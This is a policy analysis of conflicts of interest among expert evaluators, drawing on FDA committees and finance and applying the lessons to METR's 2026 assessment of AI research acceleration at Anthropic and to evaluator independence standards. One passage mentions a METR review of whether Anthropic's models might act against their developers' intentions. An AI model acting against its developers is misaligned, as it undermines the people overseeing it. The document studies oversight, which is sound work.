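An odds ratio of 1.16 is fairly close to 1.49, so the study is better evidence that a sole tie matters than that several ties are harmless. The company may also have picked its advisers because they already believed in the drug. In that case the money didn't change their minds, but a committee that included them would still lean towards the sponsor.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a recent review of the field, describes the evidence on financial conflicts among committee members as mixed. The link is strong and consistent for members of the public who testify at the meetings, where those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in a product's favour. Who selects the participants may again explain the difference. The FDA selects and screens its committee members, but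 it has little control over which members of the public speak. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, companies have paid some speakers' travel costs and asked some to come. An AI evaluator invited by a developer is somewhere between a committee member and a public speaker.

### Expertise and empty seats

Excluding people with industry ties would limit any harm those ties do, but it could also deprive a panel of some of its best members. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a waiver for a conflict averaged 0.40 on this index, and the others averaged 0.31.

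They also looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 people with enough expertise, but judged that many of them would need waivers too, and concluded that a conflict-free panel was "speculative". This is weak evidence that such panels are impossible, because the FDA had commissioned the work and they never contacted any of the 70. Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, because seven of the 16 committees they studied kept conflicts to at most 20% of appearances.

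Among the members with waivers, expertise was almost unrelated to the dollar value of their conflicts of interest. The FDA could probably have turned away those with the largest conflicts without losing its best experts.

It is harder to tell whether the extra expertise leads to better verdicts. Policy & Medicine, a trade publication, reports a study by Cooper and Golec in which committees with members who had conflicts of interest agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with the stock market's predictions. But the FDA considers its committees' advice, and investors are trying to predict the FDA's decision, so neither kind of agreement reliably shows that a committee was right about the drug.

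Congress tried limiting waivers directly. A law that took effect in October 2007 capped the number the FDA could grant, and in 2012 Congress removed the cap. In the first year of the cap, vacant seats across all the committees rose from 168 to 210, according to FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009). The drug committees accounted for 34 of the 42 extra vacancies. That looks like a cost of the cap, but the later figures don't follow the same pattern:

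| When | Cap in force? | Seats vacant |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Yes | 33% |
| 2011 | Yes | 23% |
| 2012 | Yes | up to 24% |
| 2013 | No | 14% |
| 2014 | No | 15% |
| 2023 | No | 21% |
| 2024 | No | 28% |

The figures for 2009 and 2011 come from a letter by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (2011), which argued against loosening the rules. The group pointed out that the cap allowed waivers for about 13% of participating members, while the FDA was granting them to fewer than 5%. The next two figures come from the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, in *Conflict of Interest Reform* and *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*. The rest come from the FDA's own reports.

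The cap may have made recruiting harder at first, but it can't explain most of the change in vacancies. Vacancies fell by nine or ten percentage points around the time the cap ended, but they had already fallen by ten points while it was in force, and they have since climbed to 28% without it. The FDA also granted few waivers after the cap ended, with only three among 1,115 meeting participants in 2014.

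The FDA's records of why people didn't serve support the same conclusion. Of the 1,963 people it contacted about meetings in 2014, 107 didn't serve because of a possible financial conflict and 741 didn't for other reasons. *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, also from the FDA, reports that 49 of 762 people didn't serve because of a possible financial conflict and 264 didn't for other reasons. These counts probably understate the effect of the conflict-of-interest rules, because the agency checks finances before it appoints anyone and some experts with conflicts never apply. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Congress in 2011 that the agency had delayed some meetings after it reviewed nominees' finances and had to excuse them.

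When few people have the right knowledge, a single recusal can leave a panel without expertise it needs. A committee once met without a cardiologist to consider whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. An AI panel could easily have the same problem if only one member had planned a full-size training run.

The Project On Government Oversight argued that the FDA should look harder for experts without industry ties, because a survey of 2,914 academics had found that almost half had no relationship with industry. The FDA can also draw on whole medical specialties. An AI panel would have a much smaller pool of experts, so the same advice would be much harder to follow.

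### Judging a possible future employer

Experts may also be influenced by a company they hope to work for. The best-known evidence comes from credit rating agencies, whose analysts grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, comparing their ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of the other companies they rated.

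*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion about Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt, which is debt backed by pools of loans. More accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks, and the prospect of such a job seemed to make analysts more accurate, except when they rated securities underwritten by the bank that later hired them.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, often move to private firms that defend the companies it pursues. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, lawyers who later left for such firms had been tougher than the others. For example, their cases were more likely to lead to criminal proceedings or to name the chief executive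 as a defendant. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

Two incentives could produce these results. One is to please a future employer by going easy on it. The other is to show skill by winning cases, because a law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win such cases.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they depend on whom the expert was judging. Analysts were most clearly lenient when rating their future employer. The benefits appeared when experts judged other parties, where a good record impressed employers and a lenient verdict did not particularly help them.

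AI evaluators may well go on to work for the company they assess. An evaluator who assesses Anthropic and hopes to work there is in the same position as the Cornaggia analysts. One who assesses OpenAI and hopes to work at Anthropic is closer to the SEC lawyers, except that Anthropic might also welcome a verdict that slowed OpenAI down. A ban on joining the assessed company for a year or two would deal with the worst case and keep most of the incentive to do good work.

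### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is the least restrictive remedy because it excludes nobody, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of jars of coins. The volunteers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

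Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the arrangement, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with about $17 among guessers who didn't know.

One likely reason is that advisers exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Another is that disclosure eases the adviser's conscience, since the listener has been warned. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) review this work in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* and add that disclosure sometimes increases trust in the adviser, presumably because it seems honest, but they still think researchers should disclose.

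In the experiment, strangers exchanged numbers for small sums, with no reputations at stake. A panel member has to give reasons to colleagues who can read the same evidence, and would be embarrassed to exaggerate wildly. The effect on a panel is probably smaller, though members seem just as likely to be tempted to think that declaring a tie has dealt with it.

The FDA's experience is closer to real life. In 2002 it began requiring more detail about members' conflicts of interest at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that disclosure of the required details rose to nearly 100%, but rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The disclosures let researchers such as Pham-Kanter test whether those interests mattered. AI research has very little data of this kind. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and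 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet roughly 15% to 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company.

### Does any of this carry over to AI?

The most obvious difference between FDA advisers and AI experts is the size of their holdings. In the 2007 study, the median financial interest among FDA members with waivers was $14,500. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. GAO describes a recent case in which a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms needed a waiver to take part. A former engineer at a frontier AI developer who holds $5 million of its shares has 50 times the old limit and about 345 times the median. Nobody has measured how people vote with that much at stake, because the FDA would have excluded them.

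The reassuring result about multiple ties may not apply to AI either. Drug companies compete for the same patients, so a vote for one company's product tends to hurt its rivals, and an expert who works for all of them has little to gain overall. But if a panel determined that AI research automation had crossed a threshold, every frontier developer could face restrictions at once. An evaluator with ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might favour none of them and still have a reason to protect the industry.

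Verdicts on AI research automation are also much harder to check afterwards. Employers can eventually see which analysts and lawyers were good, because they learn whether borrowers default and how courts decide cases. No one will ever observe how fast a developer's research would have gone without AI, so an accurate panel member will struggle to build a reputation for accuracy. Other experts can still judge whether the reasoning was careful, and the developer's own staff may know from internal evidence whether an evaluator understood the problem. Panel members therefore still have some incentive to show skill, but it is probably weaker than in finance, while the incentive to please is just as strong.

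A "yes" verdict on a developer could raise its share price or bring restrictions that lower it, so it isn't clear which verdict a panel member who owns its shares would prefer. The effect of a "yes" verdict on a rival is no easier to predict, since it might lead the government to restrict all developers.

A shareholder may benefit most from a verdict that research is speeding up impressively but hasn't quite reached the threshold, because it would impress people without triggering restrictions on the company. If so, the bias would be hardest to notice in close cases, where that verdict is also reasonable.

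Other ties can bias experts in different directions. A researcher who has predicted for years that AI would soon automate research would look foolish if it didn't. Donors worried about AI may push an evaluator toward alarming conclusions, while the need for access to AI companies may push the evaluator toward conclusions those companies prefer. These pressures might cancel out on a mixed panel, but an appointing body that doesn't know how strong they are would be unwise to count on that.

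Industry ties are still a concern when it is unclear which way they would push an expert, but any bias is harder to find. Lurie and the FDA agreed that a vote for a drug helped its sponsor, but disagreed about what a tie to a competitor implied. With AI, a researcher couldn't easily tell even which votes were self-interested.

A small panel drawn from a small pool would also have fewer members who could outvote a biased one. Suppose a panel of five decides by majority, in a case so close that each unbiased member is equally likely to vote either way. Suppose also that a tie to industry raises a member's chance of voting "no" from 50% to 60%, about the size of the effect Pham-Kanter found for a sole tie to the sponsor. If one member has such a tie, the chance of a "no" verdict rises only from 50% to about 54%. If all five have it, the chance rises to 68%. Real members influence one another,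 so the true figures would differ, but the calculation suggests that a panel can tolerate one conflicted expert, though not the same conflict in every member.

There appears to be no direct study of whether AI evaluators' ties change their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the incentives are bad because developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Independent evaluation therefore depends on the goodwill of a few companies. This argument gives good reason to expect some bias but doesn't measure it.

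A proper study would compare evaluators with and without a given tie on the same evidence, but there aren't yet enough cases in AI research automation to do that. Outsiders have published very few verdicts on it, and most of those outsiders share the same kinds of ties. Lurie and colleagues couldn't tell from 11 usable meetings whether ties to the sponsor mattered, but Pham-Kanter, with data from 379 meetings, found that they did.

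## What happened when outsiders assessed research acceleration at Anthropic?

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the closest thing yet to an outside determination on AI research automation. METR had no power to make a formal finding, but it examined how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of that is due to AI, which are much the same questions a panel would face.

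The assessment came at a sensitive time for Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had invited METR in while preparing to list its shares later that month. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

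METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, or a little over six person-months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

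METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR therefore checked how Anthropic interpreted its own measurements and didn't take new ones.

Those measurements included information no outsider could otherwise know, such as the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A company can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, and may never release it, so someone who tracks only public launches will miss this internal use.

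An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. This may help explain why Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had shown no speed-up as of August. A panel without access to the internal models could have worked carefully and still concluded that research had not sped up.

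### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and answers that someone can mark. Most but not all of the team agreed with this judgement, and METR wrote that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising.

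The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Way of estimating | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the benchmark analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
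| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times |

The interval in the top row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa says it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Putting easy and hard tests on one scale also requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

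METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is probably not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own models are probably the better guide to its progress. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure improvement.

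METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

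AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. It could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is relevant to another question in Anthropic's policy, whether the trend would bring still greater acceleration.

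### Is that over the line?

Anthropic's threshold requires capabilities to be advancing at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The second condition is probably easier to meet. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought the pace to 1.8 times the old one. A judge who thought METR's 80% should be 50% could still reasonably conclude that AI was responsible for a substantial part of the change.

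Whether the true figure is above two is much harder to settle, because the best estimate is almost exactly two. The benchmark analysis puts the chance that it is above two at somewhat less than even. METR's overall judgement, which draws on non-public evidence, is "around twice". Analysing the benchmark data more carefully would not plausibly narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9 enough to put it entirely above or below two.

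A judge also has to decide which baseline pace to use when testing whether progress has doubled. METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed significantly. METR acknowledged that its comparison period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest sustained progress was 20% quicker than the average for that period, the estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But AI may already have been helping by 2025. If it made progress in the comparison period 10% faster, the estimate rises to about 2.1. A reasonable person could make either of these modest adjustments.

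METR's benchmarks measure performance on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic's policy is about overall capabilities, and METR is uncertain how closely its scores track them. A strict judge could accept every number METR published and still find that METR hadn't shown the threshold was met.

Based on METR's evidence, a panel could not be certain that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't. Whether the company had to take the precautions would therefore depend on how the question was worded.

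People who know the evidence well have described it differently. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is below two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

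By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compared METR's published findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have met the threshold already. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

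### A cross-check from the researchers' own speed

Cotra also worked out how much faster the researchers would have to work for progress to double. The argument illustrates what a panel could do with limited data, and how many assumptions it would need.

- With training compute growing no faster than before, methods have to improve at more than double their old rate, as in Anthropic's own example. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
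- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a simple formula where output grows with the square root of each. Labour then has to rise by the square of the improvement, which gives four to nine times.
- Each new idea is harder to find than the last, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that the boost needed by now, after several months at the higher pace, is around ten times.

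In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thinks this lines up surprisingly well with the estimate of ten. But the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The estimate of ten also depends on the assumption about labour. If experiments matter more than Cotra supposes, the same doubling would require a much larger boost.

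Someone who finds a tenfold boost to every researcher hard to believe could use the same calculation to argue that AI can't have doubled progress. The calculation shows what else a judge must accept if they accept METR's finding, but it doesn't confirm the finding.

### What METR thought of Anthropic's own assessments

On the same day, METR published a shorter review of Anthropic's reasoning about these risks, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to go off before the danger is serious.

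The difference matters for a panel because Anthropic had looked at the same models and the same private report and told the public that it was still short of a factor of two, while METR, the outside reviewer, was less sure. METR didn't show that Anthropic was wrong, but reviewers can easily disagree when a determination depends on whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03.

METR had criticised Anthropic's methods more severely in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of the February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's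 earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

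In May, METR, an outside reviewer, noticed a gap in Anthropic's reasoning before it became important. Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation, and METR objected that it missed the possibility of a large acceleration before that point. Six months later, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before, although AI still couldn't do the most important work alone.

METR also handled corrections sensibly in the May review. It expected Anthropic to revise its report in response, so it published its original review alongside an updated one and explained how they differed, which let readers see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that METR had not examined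 whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

### What readers could not see

Withheld evidence became a much bigger problem in November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

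These gaps affect the hardest questions most. The public can debate the benchmark estimate of 1.9, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so outsiders can only accept or reject the 80% figure. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

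Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the reason Anthropic had given METR, which was that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research. Anthropic had similarly said in October that it uses outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, but can show the evidence to people who can report what they found.

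This argument is reasonable, and someone who worries about AI research automation should hesitate to demand that a company publish a guide to it. But secrecy also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and Anthropic decided what to redact. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report, and he suggests that Congress demand the full version.

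METR seems to have been able to publish less when it had more access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. In November METR had seen far more, but most of its best evidence stayed secret. A panel on research automation would need the deeper kind of access, so it probably couldn't publish most of its best evidence either.

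Redactions also make conflicts of interest matter more, because outsiders who haven't seen the evidence can't easily rebut a biased reading of it. They make the dissent within METR's team hard to interpret too, since a dissenter who relied on redacted material couldn't have explained the disagreement in public.

### A job offer and a dropped check

METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Credit rating analysts were most clearly lenient in a similar situation, when they rated a company that later hired them. Declining the offer removes much of the concern, though someone who has refused one offer may still hope for another.

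Having a colleague check the work was a sensible compromise. METR could have removed the person with the conflict of interest from the project, but the whole effort amounted to two and a half full-time people, so the team could have lost a large part of its capacity and perhaps knowledge that nobody else on it had. Checking works better for calculations than for judgements such as the 80%, because a reviewer can confirm that a figure is defensible but not that someone without the conflict would have chosen it.

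Anthropic offered a job to a person whom METR considered qualified to assess it. AI developers will probably want to hire most good candidates for a panel, so an appointing body that excluded everyone a developer had tried to recruit would be excluding people partly because they were qualified.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing an awkward result. But the check could have helped METR work out the cause of the acceleration, as well as judge the company's priorities, because moving computing power from safety research to capabilities research would speed up capabilities without any automation. If a company can withdraw part of an assessment, the panel doesn't fully control what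 it judges.

METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised the redactions anyway, in measured terms. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have been blunter with guaranteed access.

### Too close and too small?

In September, before any of these findings appeared, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Besides the social and financial ties, SE Gyges pointed out that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. SE Gyges also objected to the comparison Anthropic's chief executive drew with bank supervisors, who work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. In October, *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), an article for the legal forum Just Security,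 also questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

METR once said much the same about itself. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, early models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. METR called that early work informal pilots and said its priority was developing the science of evaluation. It now has a much larger role but no more legal power than it had then.

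The complaint that METR is too small is right about some tasks but not others. Thirty-five people can't monitor everything that thousands of Anthropic employees do, but the November assessment needed only two and a half people to answer one question about one company. Doing the same continuously at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would take seven or eight people, more than a quarter of METR's technical staff. That would be a heavy but not absurd load, and METR lists tracking AI self-improvement among the uses of its new funding.

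The best evidence that METR is not too close to Anthropic is its published work. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, several of them critical. In May, it wrote that the company's evidence was inadequate. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR suggested that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said it had not reached.

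METR also doesn't seem to have settled on its findings beforehand. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the CSET report, hadn't expected one either, and had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or wording but agreed each time with its conclusion that the risk was low. The risk may simply have been low. But METR hasn't yet had to tell Anthropic that its main conclusion was wrong when the company would have to do something expensive as a result. A panel's independence would matter most in that case, and METR's friendly relations with Anthropic have not been tested by such a disagreement.

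SE Gyges suggests two improvements that wouldn't require replacing METR. Anthropic could sign a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers beyond the right to publish. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that doesn't protect a particular one that has become inconvenient. METR could also hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results. Currently, METR discloses its own ties and decides which of them matter.

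## What do the independence rules for AI evaluators require, and what do they miss?

AI evaluators have no licensing body, so most of the rules on their independence come from the evaluators themselves or from the companies they assess. A panel could adopt one of these sets of rules, but each has gaps, and some clauses are strict enough to make recruiting harder.

### Four sets of rules

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires, among other conditions, that the developer of the system under test did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, with the help of a checklist, but a person with such a conflict can generally stay on the evaluation. METR, SecureBio and the evaluator Transluce were early users of the standard.

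More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a non-binding public letter about evaluators who work inside developers. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR, IFP and GovAI, all signing in a personal capacity. They think that no frontier developer should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment should never depend on the findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business, since it is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool.

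METR's own policy relies on the thought experiment that Bak-Coleman borrowed, imagining how a reasonable outsider would react to the full details of a conflict of interest, including what the conflicted person contributed to the assessment. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

This test can catch a tie that nobody thought to put on a checklist. It also allows for the person's role, since a tie matters less if the person only checked the arithmetic than if they wrote the conclusion. But METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's view, and people who share an office building with developers' staff may find such ties more ordinary than most outsiders would.

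Section 3.6.1 of Anthropic's policy sets out the criteria for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid, and no conflicts of interest with Anthropic. At a minimum, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may not have a relative, romantic partner or housemate there. The rules for individual reviewers also apply to everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

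The table compares the four. "General duty" means a duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest in general, with no mention of this one, and "outsider test" means METR's thought experiment.

| Tie | AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum letter | METR policy | Anthropic criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Disclosure, including jobs at direct competitors | General duty | Outsider test | General ban on conflicts |
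| Past job | No question | General duty | Outsider test | Not in the stated minimum |
| Job talks | No question | General duty | Outsider test | Not in the stated minimum |
| Shares | Disclosure | General duty | Outsider test | None allowed |
| Relatives and friends | Disclosure of a spouse's direct holdings | General duty | Outsider test | No relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic |
| Funders | No disclosure of donors' stakes | Funding that survives an unwelcome finding | No gifts from frontier developers' staff | Not in the stated minimum |
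| Payment | No financial control by the developer | None that depends on findings | None accepted from AI companies, apart from free tokens | Revenue not entirely dependent on AI companies |
| Competitors | Disclosure of a competitor's stake | Ownership ban covers every frontier developer | Outsider test | Minimum covers ties to Anthropic only |
| Need for access | No safeguard | Protection from retaliation | No safeguard in the outsider test | Success not entirely dependent on AI companies |

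Under Anthropic's criteria, an engineer who left Anthropic last spring, still owns shares and now works for a non-profit evaluator couldn't review Anthropic's risk reports. If the engineer sold every share in a tender offer, the stated minimum would no longer prevent a review the next day, even though the engineer's friendships and loyalties would be the same. Under AEF-1, the engineer could take part with or without the shares, and the checklist prompts disclosure of the shares but not of the old job.

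### What the lawmakers have left open

The FRONTIER Act could turn some of these voluntary rules into law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits. Its account of the sponsors' summary gives no test of independence, the part a panel would most need. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. A company gives up little by endorsing independent audits before "independent" is defined.

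Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The argument about records seems especially strong for research automation, because if a company kept no log, nobody can reconstruct years later how often staff had to rescue an agent's experiment.

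Congress isn't moving quickly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The code calls for independent outside evaluations of the most capable models, but describes the access evaluators should have only in general terms. It also lets developers go without an outside evaluator if they searched early and failed to appoint anyone suitably qualified. The stricter the definition of "independent", the more easily a developer could use this exception. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications and independence evaluators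 should have.

### Past jobs and job offers

When Bak-Coleman mapped the ties of the AI Evaluator Forum's members, people involved in the forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. After reading it, Bak-Coleman (2026) complained in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the 19-page document doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. About a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. By comparison, medical journal editors have a conflict policy of about one page. The forum does not appear to have replied publicly to this second article, published on December 3, but it had already acknowledged in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary".

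The AEF-1 checklist has a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman's clearest criticism is that this question covers only present work. An engineer who leaves OpenAI on Friday and starts evaluating it on Monday can truthfully answer "no". So can someone who has just finished a consulting contract, or who has an unanswered job offer from the company.

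Bak-Coleman gives three examples. A team member on METR's November assessment of Anthropic had discussed a job with the company. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, and he is also listed as a contributor to OpenAI's own safety document for that model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. That report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job at OpenAI.

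These cases show that the checklist misses relevant ties, but there is no sign that those ties changed any of the three people's conclusions. METR disclosed the job talks even though the checklist didn't require it. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, and a careful evaluator might report a recent job under that general rule. But a checklist is most useful for evaluators who are less careful, or who sincerely believe that their old job doesn't matter.

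The obvious fix is to add a look-back period. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before a paper was submitted, and other leading journals have similar rules. If the same period were added to AEF-1 in December 2026, it would reach back to December 2022, just after ChatGPT launched. Nearly everyone who has worked on modern chatbots at a frontier developer would then have an interest to declare.

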